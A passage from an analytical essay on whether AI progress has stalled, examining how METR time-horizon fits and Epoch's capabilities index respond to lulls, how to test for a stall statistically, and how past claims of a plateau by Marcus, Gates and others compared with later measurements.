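What the fit shows depends on which models go into it and when someone runs it.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time at month 24 | At month 30 | At month 48 |
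|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 4.0 months | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |
| The latest 12 models | 4.0 months | 9.2 months | 4.0 months |
| Only models that set a record | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.9 months |

At month 30, after half a year with no growth, the doubling time fitted to all 31 models has lengthened by only 13%. The six flat points at the end tilt the fitted line just slightly because the other 25 lie on a perfect exponential.

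The latest 12 models include six from before the lull and six from the flat stretch, and the doubling time fitted to them more than doubles. The lull would affect a shorter window even more. A line fitted to only the latest six models has a slope of zero, so it has no doubling time.

By month 48, the order of the two fits has reversed. The short window gives a doubling time of four months, which is how long every doubling in the past 18 months took. The fit to all models gives 4.9 months, longer than it gave during the lull and longer than the true average of 4.6 months (48 months divided by 10.5 doublings). A straight line cannot follow a pause halfway through the series, so it is too high at the start and too low at the end. A long-term doubling time can therefore lengthen after progress has fully recovered.

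The fit to records behaves differently from both. It gains no points during the lull, so its doubling time is the same at month 30 as at month 24, and would stay the same however long the lull lasted. The lull affects the estimate only when a new record appears below the old line. The estimated doubling time then lengthens, even though growth has just resumed.

A simple remedy is to repeat the standing record for every month without a new one. In the invented series, this gives a doubling time of 4.5 months at month 30, the same as the fit to all models. But it treats a month in which METR published nothing as a month without progress, so its accuracy depends on METR's coverage.

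### Which models METR puts in its fit

During 2025, METR added DeepSeek and Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking to its public chart, although none of these openly available models was at the frontier. This is evidence against the claim in *How to game the METR plot* that METR adds models only when it expects them to push the frontier. METR also says that it sometimes measures models to answer research questions or out of curiosity, and that it publishes every horizon it is confident in once the model is public.

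The criticism applies better to the trend line than to the chart. In January 2026, METR counted 17 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1 as state of the art, and 11 of the 14 it remeasured on TH1.1. It had left some models out of the remeasurement partly because they were far from the frontier at release and so unlikely to change the estimated trend. That reasoning makes sense for a trend fitted to frontier models, whereas a weak new model would pull down a line fitted to all models.

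So METR's published doubling time probably behaves much like the fit to records in the invented series. If it stays at four months while no new record appears, that isn't evidence that growth has continued, because nothing has happened that could change it. The useful information during a lull is how long ago the last record was set and how METR's measurements of newer models compare with it.

Fitting only the records could also distort the doubling time in ordinary periods. Gulyas's values allow a check, because six of the 18 models did not set a record. A line through all 18 reproduces the published doubling time of 130 days, while a line through only the 12 records gives 142 days, so leaving out the other models makes progress look slower here. Three of the six came out in October 2024 or earlier, and the two earliest were weaker than the first GPT-4, so the line through all 18 starts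 lower and rises more steeply. The sample is small, and a period with many weak late releases would give the opposite result. Still, this is evidence against the suspicion that METR's trend is fast because it leaves out disappointing models.

Delays in measurement can also create a two-month lull on the chart that later disappears. METR places each model at its release date, however late the measurement arrives. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, and METR added it on 4 February 2026, 55 days later. Gemini 3 Pro took 77 days. Until METR added these models, the right-hand edge of the chart showed a gap. A lull is therefore better measured from the release of the last record-setting model to the release of the newest model with a published measurement than by the time since METR last updated the page.

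### A lost half-year or a slower pace

A lull's effect on a forecast depends on how fast growth is afterwards. If growth resumes at the old rate, the lull is a one-off delay, and every future milestone arrives later by the length of the lull. If growth resumes at a lower rate, the slope of the trend has changed, and the delay grows with each further doubling.

The standard milestone is a horizon of 167 hours, the number of working hours in a month. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees begin to produce value after roughly that much work. A model with a 16-hour horizon is log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings away from it. The table counts the months from the date of the 16-hour record.

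| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | The same, after a six-month delay | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 1 | 4 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 167 hours (a work month) | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 19.5 months | 27 months |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 7.0 | 28 months | 34 months | 56 months |

The delay postpones the next doubling by more than the slower pace does. The two effects are equal after one and a half doublings, at a horizon of 45 hours. Beyond that, the slower pace has the larger effect, and it postpones the work-year horizon by 28 months, compared with six for the delay. Which of the two has happened therefore matters little for the next few models, but a forecast for the end of the decade depends on it.

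Kwa and colleagues found the same asymmetry from a much earlier starting point. o1's horizon of 39 minutes was about eight doublings short of a work month, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time in their example. Halving o1's horizon would have delayed the milestone by one doubling time, 0.6 years. Making the doubling time twice as long would have delayed it by another 4.8 years. At a four-month doubling time, a six-month lull therefore adds as much error to a forecast as overestimating the current horizon by a factor of 2.8.

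A forecaster in a lull also has to decide where to start, and the same measurements can give three different forecasts on the same day. The line through the records reaches 167 hours 13.5 months after the 16-hour record. Six months after that record, with nothing better since, that date is 7.5 months away, but meeting it assumes that the next models will return to the line. Restarting from 16 hours today with the same slope puts 167 hours 13.5 months away, and using the 9.2-month doubling time of the latest 12 models instead puts it 31 months away.

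Published forecasts differ for similar reasons. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicts that AI will reach month-long software tasks at the end of 2027 if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, and at the end of 2029 if the doubling time returns to seven months. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate from the long-run trend was late 2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If growth followed the trend of 2024 and early 2025, they gave a 50% chance that the date would fall in 2027 or early 2028. They were much less confident in that trend, which was fitted to six models.

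The success threshold hardly affects the doubling time, but it does affect these dates. In the same *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* forecasts, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the dates by a few months at the recent pace and by about a year at the long-run pace. Models need about two more doublings to reach the same task length at 80%, and doublings take longer when growth is slower.

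A six-month pause would move the end-of-2027 forecast to the middle of 2028. A lasting return to the seven-month doubling time, starting from a 16-hour record, would delay the work-month mark by ten months and the work-year mark by 21 months. The chart can look the same in both cases six months after the last record.

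## How long must progress stand still before the trend is in doubt?

Suppose METR measures a record horizon, and a frontier model released some months later gets exactly the same result. Growth may have stopped, or it may have continued while measurement error hid it. The two explanations imply different gains, so we can calculate how strongly a flat result favours one over the other.

If the horizon doubles every four months, the true gain after m months is m/4 doublings. If growth stopped on the day of the record, the true gain is zero. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.95 doublings, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two models' measurements is 0.95 × √2, or 1.34 doublings. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, because both models are tested on the same tasks, it is 0.95 doublings.

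| Months since the record | True gain on trend, in doublings | Chance of no measured gain on trend, independent errors | The same, correlated errors | Likelihood ratio for a stop at zero gain, independent errors | The same, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 23% | 15% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 7% | 2% | 3 | 9 |
| 12 | 3 | 1% | under 0.1% | 12 | 146 |

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a result is if growth has stopped than if the trend has held. With normally distributed errors it equals

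exp((d² − 2dg) / 2s²)

where d is the gain on trend, g is the measured gain and s is the standard error of the difference. The last two columns use g = 0.

The 7% is the chance of seeing no gain if the trend holds, which is easily mistaken for the chance that the trend still holds. The chance of a stop also depends on how likely a stop seemed beforehand. Someone who gave it 10% starts with odds of 1 to 9. Eight flat months multiply those odds by 3 if the errors are independent, which makes them 3 to 9, or 25%. If the errors are correlated, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. Four flat months would have raised the 10% only to 13% with independent errors or 16% with correlated ones, while twelve would raise it to 57% or 94%.

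A more sceptical person who started at 30% would reach 56% or 80% after eight months without measured gains. METR's data do little to settle which starting point is right, because *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that a curve that levels off fits the data about as well as an exponential.

A new record can still be evidence that progress has stopped if the gain is small. The likelihood ratio is 1 when the measured gain is half the gain expected on trend, so after eight months, a model that doubles the old record favours neither a stop nor a continued trend. If the model beats the record by only 20%, the result favours a stop by a ratio of 2.3, assuming independent errors. A small new record can therefore provide almost the same evidence as no new record.

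### What could change these numbers

The result depends most on the assumed standard error. Opus 4.6 was close to the ceiling of METR's suite, and most earlier models had smaller standard errors, of about 0.5 doublings. If errors are that small and independent, eight flat months give a likelihood ratio of 55 instead of 3 and raise a 10% chance of a stop to 86%. A suite with enough long tasks would therefore give stronger evidence in eight months than the saturated one could in twelve. Near the ceiling, the calculation also overstates the evidence for a stop, because a suite without harder tasks makes real gains look smaller.

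The doubling time is uncertain too. The reanalysis of trajectories puts it at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. From the low end of that interval to the high end, the chance of no measured gain after eight months rises from 5% to 12%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 3.7 to 2.0.

Growth could also have slowed without stopping. If it had slowed to a doubling every eight months, the true gain after eight months would be one doubling. A flat result favours a complete stop over this slowdown by a ratio of only 1.3, or 1.7 with correlated errors. So a flat result can cast doubt on the four-month trend without showing that progress has stopped.

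The calculation also assumes that the new model represents the frontier. In 2025, METR measured a horizon of 39 minutes for the June version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. tdko, a pseudonymous forum user, compared this with two older models, o3 at 90 minutes and Claude Opus 4 at 80. Gemini was 1.2 doublings below o3, although it came out seven weeks later. With a standard error of 0.4 doublings per model, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a stop. But two months after Gemini, GPT-5 set a record of 2 hours 17 minutes. Gemini's result was evidence about one company's model on one kind of task. tdko had rightly advised against a large update, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had never done especially well on SWE-bench.

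Several new models provide more evidence than one, but the improvement is limited because all of them are compared with the same noisy old record. If three frontier models come out eight months after the record and their average gain is zero, the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 5. Assuming independent errors, it could not exceed 9 however many new models were added.

A second benchmark avoids that limit if its errors are independent of the first one's. If both are flat and equally noisy, together they give 3 × 3, or 9. If one is flat and the other is exactly on trend, the evidence cancels out. Real benchmarks are less independent than this. For instance, if companies shifted training away from programming, every programming benchmark could flatten in the same months.

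The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a good candidate for a second benchmark because its scores are more precise relative to the pace of progress. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. The record rose by 11.3 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or 1.3 points a month, so the error equals a little over two months of progress, compared with nearly four for Opus 4.6 on METR's chart. If the ECI record did not rise for eight months, the likelihood ratio in favor of a stop would be about 21, assuming independent errors. That would raise a 10% chance of a stop to 70%.

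### How often records arrive

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a new frontier model to measure. Often we know only that no new record has appeared, and then it matters how far apart records usually are.

Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's year in the lead. The 16 gaps between their release dates average 52 days, and the longest lasted 98. The final record, set by Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, is doubtful because one edition of the index scores the model at 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. With or without it, the average gap is close to 50 days.

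If records arrived at random at this average rate, the chance that a gap lasts longer than t days would be e^(−t/52). For a single gap, the chance of lasting more than six months, or 182 days, is 3%. The chance that at least one of sixteen gaps lasts that long is 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%. The 39% is the right figure for judging the longest of the sixteen, so a six-month gap is weaker evidence of a change than it would be if only one gap had been examined.

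Records have come more regularly than that. If they came at random, the longest of sixteen gaps would exceed 98 days about 93% of the time. Companies plan their releases, and training a new model takes months, so two large steps from the same company rarely come in the same week. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic took 73 days to go from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, another 70 to 4.7 and another 42 to 4.8. OpenAI took 84 days from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and another 49 to GPT-5.5. When several companies work on such schedules, long gaps between releases are rare. The companies also watch each other. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored within 0.3 points of each other on the ECI.

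If records arrived at random, someone who had already waited 98 days should expect to wait another 52, just as on the first day. If releases are planned, a record is overdue by then, and each further week without one is more surprising. Under the release schedules of 2024 to 2026, a six-month gap would have less than a 3% chance of occurring. It would primarily be evidence about release timing, though, because a company can delay a model it has already trained.

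The number of records is a poor guide to the pace of progress. The three longest gaps between records since GPT-4's lead came one after another, between June 2024 and March 2025, and lasted 84, 96 and 98 days. Over those nine months the record rose by 15 points, or about 20 a year. Over the next 13 months records came much more often, but the steps were smaller, and the record rose at about 15 points a year. When more companies release models more often, they divide the same growth into smaller steps, so records become more frequent without the index rising faster.

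Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a new record, however small. For example, GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by half a point. Epoch AI notes that some models lost the lead by margins within the confidence intervals, and that several leads would last moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

A stricter rule would count a new record only if it beat the last one that counted by at least 3 points, about one standard error. Applied to the index data, this rule lengthens the longest gap since June 2024 from 98 days to 174, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October. GPT-5 misses the threshold by a tenth of a point. The longer gap does not indicate a stall, because the index gained 3.4 points during it and another 4.2 in the next two months. Requiring a margin helps avoid counting luck as progress, but it also makes long gaps normal, so a larger margin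 calls for a longer gap before the trend is in doubt.

### A record is partly luck

The calculation in the first table treats the old record as a typical measurement, although records tend to be too high.

If three models have the same true horizon, and their measurements have independent errors with a standard error of 0.95 doublings, the highest of the three measurements will on average be 0.8 doublings too high. That makes the horizon look about 75% longer than it is. If a company then released a model of the same ability, its measured horizon would typically be more than 40% below the record because of regression to the mean.

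In this example, the chance that a frontier model shows no gain eight months after the record is 16%, more than double the 7% in the table. The effect is smaller when the models share much of their error, and larger when the record is the best result from more than three models.

The same luck can make progress look faster than it is. Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate put it above the earlier trend line, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The jump was not very surprising. Opus 4.5, released 73 days earlier, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A four-month doubling time accounts for 0.6 of the 1.2 doublings between the two models, and the remaining 0.6 is about half a standard error of the difference between the two estimates.

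Any luck in a record result also affects forecasts based on it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours, if the horizon could still be measured, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

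Cotra relied on more than the 12-hour figure. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that take people weeks or months. Raising the forecast was reasonable. Even if the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, doubling every four months would bring it to 34 hours by the end of December. Starting from 12 hours, it would reach 78. To reach 100 hours, growth would have to be faster or the starting point higher than measured.

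The January range of 15 to 40 hours was probably too narrow for a forecast of a measured value. It spans 1.4 doublings, but with a standard error of 0.95 doublings, the middle 60% of measurements would span 1.6 even if the forecaster knew the true horizon exactly. A measurement outside the range would therefore have been weak evidence against the forecast of growth.

### Someone is always watching a flat chart

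According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is tapering off or accelerating, or for confirmation of what they already believed. There are also dozens of other charts to choose from.

Suppose someone follows ten benchmarks that all keep growing on trend, each as noisy as in the first table and with independent errors. After eight months, a given benchmark has a 7% chance of showing no gain, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 51%. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, one would have to wait about nine months with a single benchmark and 14 months with ten. Benchmarks that share errors behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but nobody knows exactly how many.

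Results from a single benchmark can also be charted in several ways. The analyst can choose the success rate, the first and last dates, and whether to include unreleased models. Using internal data, OpenAI reported that its agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Naam used OpenAI's data from June to October to look at the task length that agents complete with 80% success, and emphasised how slowly it had grown compared with forecasts. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they give different impressions of the same agents.

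A chart may also show no change because there is too little data to detect one. In a study of whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI found a faster pace on three of four metrics. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so it could easily have missed a real change of pace. The lack of measured acceleration on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence for steady growth.

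The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Someone can therefore support a claim of either acceleration or a stall by choosing which chart to show.

### A test to fix in advance

Writing down the test before the data arrive avoids both traps. The following version uses METR's 50% horizon as its main series and runs for eight months. It requires a task suite whose ceiling is well above current models' horizons, and old and new models must be tested on the same version of that suite.

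The clock starts on the day of registration, and the starting level comes from a trend line through earlier frontier models. If the test started from the latest record instead, any luck in that record would skew the result. Seven to nine months after registration, METR measures three new flagship models from at least two companies. It is realistic to expect enough releases in that window. April and May 2026 alone brought Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and thezvi noted in *AI #196* that both OpenAI and Google had new models out again by late November. Getting the models measured is harder because METR skips some releases, so the rules should declare the test void if fewer than three results exist.

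If the trend line gives the starting level with a standard error of 0.3 doublings (an invented but plausible figure), each new model has a standard error of 0.95 doublings, and the errors are independent, then the standard error of the average gain is 0.63 doublings. The table shows how to read the result, with horizons for a starting level of 16 hours.

| Average gain after eight months | Horizon reached | How to read it |
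|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 doublings | Under 23 hours | Strong evidence against the four-month trend |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 23 to 45 hours | Undecided; growth at half the pace would give 1 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 45 to 91 hours | Consistent with the trend; evidence against a stop and against a doubled pace |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 91 to 181 hours | Undecided between the trend and a doubled pace |
| Over 3.5 | Over 181 hours | Strong evidence that the pace has doubled |

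The average gain falls below half a doubling less than 1% of the time if the trend holds, and 79% of the time if growth has stopped. An average gain of exactly zero would raise an initial 10% chance that growth has stopped to about 95%, compared with 25% for the single model and single record in the first table. The improvement comes from using three models and a better starting level, and requires no extra waiting.

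The ECI can serve as a check on METR's chart. At the pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the record ECI score should rise by 10 to 11 points in eight months, so a gain of less than 3 points would confirm a flat result on METR's chart. If the two disagree, the first thing to look for is a problem with one of the measurements, such as a ceiling or a change in the tasks. Adding benchmarks after seeing the results would bring back the problem of the ten charts, as would checking after every release and stopping at the first flat result, because each extra look makes it more likely that a flat result will turn up by chance.

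The upper half of the table applies the same standard to claims of acceleration. The most prominent is METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, dates the change to around October 2025 and gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. If the doubling time was four months before the change, twice the pace would produce four doublings in eight months. Three new models that average only two doublings over that period would be strong evidence against the estimate.

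They would be weak evidence against a speed-up by a factor of 1.3, which gives 2.6 doublings. With the assumed noise, a speed-up of that size would end up in the "consistent with the trend" row about 40% of the time. Detecting it would take a longer test or a more precise suite. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To confirm a doubled pace from a 16-hour start, the suite would need to measure horizons of more than 181 hours, over a month of human work.

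The rules must also name the models the claim covers. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the case for acceleration became much clearer once METR included Anthropic's internal models. A result on public models could therefore count against the claim that the public frontier is advancing faster. To test the claim about Anthropic's own pace, METR would need access to the company's best internal model at both the start and the end of the eight months.

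## Which earlier lulls were taken for a stall, and what followed?

The critics who made the best-known claims that AI had stalled did not say in advance how to test those claims, but we can still compare what each critic expected with what Epoch AI and METR later measured.

### Marcus and the wall, 2022

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improved in a regular way with more data. Marcus objected that this research measured how well models predict words, which is far from understanding them. He compared the regularity to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed.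 He also cited newer work from DeepMind and Google, in which models larger than GPT-3 became more fluent but hardly more truthful.

Marcus gave no date or figure. He expected that scaling (making models and datasets larger) would not produce trustworthy AI by itself, and he recommended combining neural networks with the explicit rules of ordinary software. One of his examples was a 2021 competition in the computer game NetHack, where a rule-based program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

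A year later OpenAI released GPT-4. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the ECI record rose from 118.6 with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023. On METR's TH1 suite, a later version of GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds and GPT-4 had one of 5.4 minutes, which is 3.2 doublings longer. Scaling probably produced much of this gain, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took nearly 70 times as much computing power as GPT-3's. The size of the gain is less clear, because the interval for GPT-3.5's ECI score runs from 104 to 122.

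Marcus says people have misread his 2022 essay. He told Communications of the ACM that it "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and in May 2026, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he again described its subject as the limits of pure scaling. The text mostly supports his account, although the title and the line about diminishing returns could be read as saying that progress was stalling. He now credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters, and considers that a vindication. On his reading, the essay's claim is compatible with progress at any speed, so it was never evidence of a stall.

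### GPT-4's year in the lead

GPT-4 then led the ECI for about a year, by Epoch AI's count. In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. Gates expected systems to become cheaper and more reliable over the next two to five years, and added that he could be wrong about the plateau.

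In April 2024, Marcus disputed a claim that the capabilities of large language models (LLMs) double every 5 to 14 months. He pointed out that the study behind the claim had measured how much less computing power models needed to reach a given level of performance, not whether performance was rising. His post, *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, showed accuracy flattening after GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on a newspaper word puzzle.

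MMLU scores have a ceiling, so on their own they would be weak evidence of a lull. But the ECI and METR's time horizons also flattened. The table uses Epoch AI's data, which takes METR's values from TH1.

| Model | Release | ECI | METR horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 6.6 minutes |
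| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 9.2 minutes (November version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 18.7 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 22 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the ECI rose by 2.5 points in 14 months, or 2.2 points a year. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the ECI record, joined at the breakpoint that gave the smallest errors. That breakpoint was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The first slope is much steeper than 2.2 because that line begins in December 2021 and includes the rise to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A single straight line fits clearly worse, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

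Part of the apparent slowdown in the flat year comes from GPT-4 having been unusually good for its date. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend, rising at about 6 points a year, to the record-setting models that do not reason at length before answering. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above that line and GPT-4o is 1.7 below it. About two-thirds of the shortfall over the 14 months between the two models therefore comes from GPT-4 starting above the trend, and one-third from GPT-4o falling below it.

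Noise could account for some of the rest. The intervals in the September 2026 data imply standard errors of about 2.8 points for GPT-4 and 2.0 for GPT-4o, or 3.4 for the difference if the errors are independent. At the later rate of 15.5 points a year, the record would have risen by 18 points instead of 2.6, a gap of more than four standard errors. At the earlier average of 8.3 points a year, it would have risen by 9.7, a gap of two standard errors. So progress was almost certainly slower than it later became, and probably slower than the average of the years before the breakpoint. Marcus was right about the previous 13 months, but Epoch AI's best fit dates the acceleration to the month he published.

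Growth resumed before reasoning models arrived, although they are usually credited with the recovery. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, almost three months before OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, and its horizon was nearly three times that of GPT-4 Turbo. The record among non-reasoning models rose at 11 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Reasoning models added a large jump on top of this growth. In the September 2026 data, o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the record had gained less than 4 points in the 18 months since GPT-4.

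That jump may also explain why the breakpoint comes five months before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so the fit cannot show a sudden rise in September and has to start the steeper line sooner. On METR's time horizons, Epoch AI puts the acceleration in October 2024. Epoch AI later compared eight kinds of curve on the three measures that had sped up, and the one that did best combined a jump with a trend two to three times steeper for reasoning models. But the label "reasoning" covers several changes from those months, including heavier training by trial and reward and more computing power per answer, and the data can't separate their effects.

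By a rough estimate, the frontier in June 2026 would have been some 8 to 16 months behind without reasoning models. Extending the non-reasoning line to that date gives 144 points, a level that the reasoning trend passed in early 2025. Extending the faster pace of 11 points a year from GPT-4.5 gives 152, which the reasoning trend passed in September 2025. The true delay might have been shorter, because companies without reasoning models would have put their effort elsewhere.

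The flat year caused no lasting delay. If scores had risen steadily from GPT-4's at the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, they would have reached 140.5 in December 2024, when o1 scored 142.3.

### Orion and larger training runs

In November 2024, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, published in The Information, revived talk of a "wall" in AI progress. The report was about OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources said that Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. They said it was better at language but did not consistently beat GPT-4 at programming. A passage quoted by Marketing AI Institute gives part of the explanation, which is that developers had used up most of what they could get from publicly available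 text.

In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus took this as settling the matter and predicted grim economics for companies whose valuations depended on further scaling. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said on a podcast that adding processors at the same rate no longer brought the same gains in intelligence. Sparks (2024), at Georgetown, generalised further, writing in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that evidence was mounting that explosive, exponential AI growth might be coming to an end. By early December, according to Mind Matters (2024), Marcus was saying that the chief executives of Microsoft and Google had both acknowledged that gains were getting harder.

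Two people gave good replies. An OpenAI employee quoted by Marketing AI Institute said that scaling now had two dimensions, training and inference, which is the computing a model does while it answers. The pseudonymous writer gwern, commenting on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), wrote that researchers had long known about the diminishing returns, had measured them, and had used them to design and forecast the models.

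Diminishing returns need not slow progress. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in computing power adds ten points to a score. Each further point then takes more computing power than the last, so critics can truthfully say that returns are falling. But if companies increase their computing power tenfold every year, the score still rises by ten points a year. Its rise slows only when companies can no longer afford increases that large.

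OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the leak turned out to be accurate. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had scored about 21 points lower than GPT-4, though with a very wide interval. GPT-4.5 scored 5 points lower than o1, which was already two months old.

The conclusion about AI as a whole was wrong. When The Information published its report, the ECI record was two months old. o1 raised it by 6 points three weeks after Sparks's note, and o3 added another 4 in April 2025. On METR's TH1 suite, the record horizon went from 30 minutes in October 2024 to 91 minutes with o3, a doubling every 108 days. The critics were right that larger training runs had begun to yield less, but they focused on that one source of progress while companies were moving their effort to another.

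### GPT-5 and the missing leap

In 2025, Marcus cited the absence of GPT-5 as one sign that scaling had run out (*Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*). GPT-5 came out on 7 August and disappointed many people who had hoped for a leap, but it beat the previous ECI record, held by o3-pro, by 2.5 points.

GPT-5 scored 150.0, almost exactly the 150.1 that Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models predicted for its release date. The disappointment probably had more to do with the size of the steps than the pace. GPT-4 had delivered a year's progress at once, while nine other models held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By the time GPT-5 arrived, people had already used models that made up most of the 24-point gap between the two. Epoch AI also compared the benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements in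 both. On these measures, Gates's doubts about GPT-5 were mistaken.

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes and o3's at 91. That is 0.6 doublings in 113 days, or one every 192 days, so a reader could reasonably have suspected a slowdown. Most of the apparent slowdown disappeared in January 2026, when METR moved to TH1.1 and the values changed to 214 and 121 minutes, or one doubling every 137 days.

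Ryan Greenblatt, in his essay on GPT-5, took neither side. He put the doubling time for 2025 at 135 days, about 50% faster than the historical rate, but thought this might reflect a single bump when o3 came out. He was struck by the absence of very large jumps, even though companies had scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal and several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's. Earlier in the year, he had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 doublings short.

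Greenblatt judged progress to be somewhat faster than before but still moved his forecasts later. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. These judgments are consistent because the measurements counted against a sudden takeoff in 2025 and, in his view, also made it less likely that capabilities had begun to level off shortly after GPT-4.

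A short lull did follow. By mid-November, the ECI record was 3.6 points behind the trend line, or about three months of progress. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro then brought it back to the line by 11 December. Greenblatt had expected METR's horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which would have taken it from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 7.5 hours in early February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was higher, at 12 hours, but 7.5 hours is well within its wide interval, so the estimate doesn't show that the pace was faster than he expected.

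### How much is the track record worth?

The measured records rose substantially in the year after each of these claims. The table compares the record at the end of the month of each claim with the record 12 months later.

| Claim or disappointment | ECI record | 12 months later | METR horizon | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022 | 118.6 | 125.8 | 36 seconds | 5.4 minutes |
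| Gates, October 2023 | 126.2 | 136.6 | 5.4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Marcus, April 2024 | 127.6 | 147.1 | 8.6 minutes | 91 minutes |
| Orion report, November 2024 | 136.6 | 153.1 | 30 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 3.6 hours | 16 hours or more |

(The ECI values in the first row come from Epoch AI's earlier data and the others from its September 2026 data. The horizons in the last row are from TH1.1, the others from TH1.)

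The table is fairly damning of the critics' timing, but it is much weaker evidence that the next claim of a stall will fail, because most of its rows don't describe a lull. The ECI record was two months old when the Orion report appeared, and GPT-5 had just set a new one when it disappointed people. The data for March 2022 are too poor to tell whether there was a lull. The only long lull in the table, GPT-4's year, accounts for two of the five rows.

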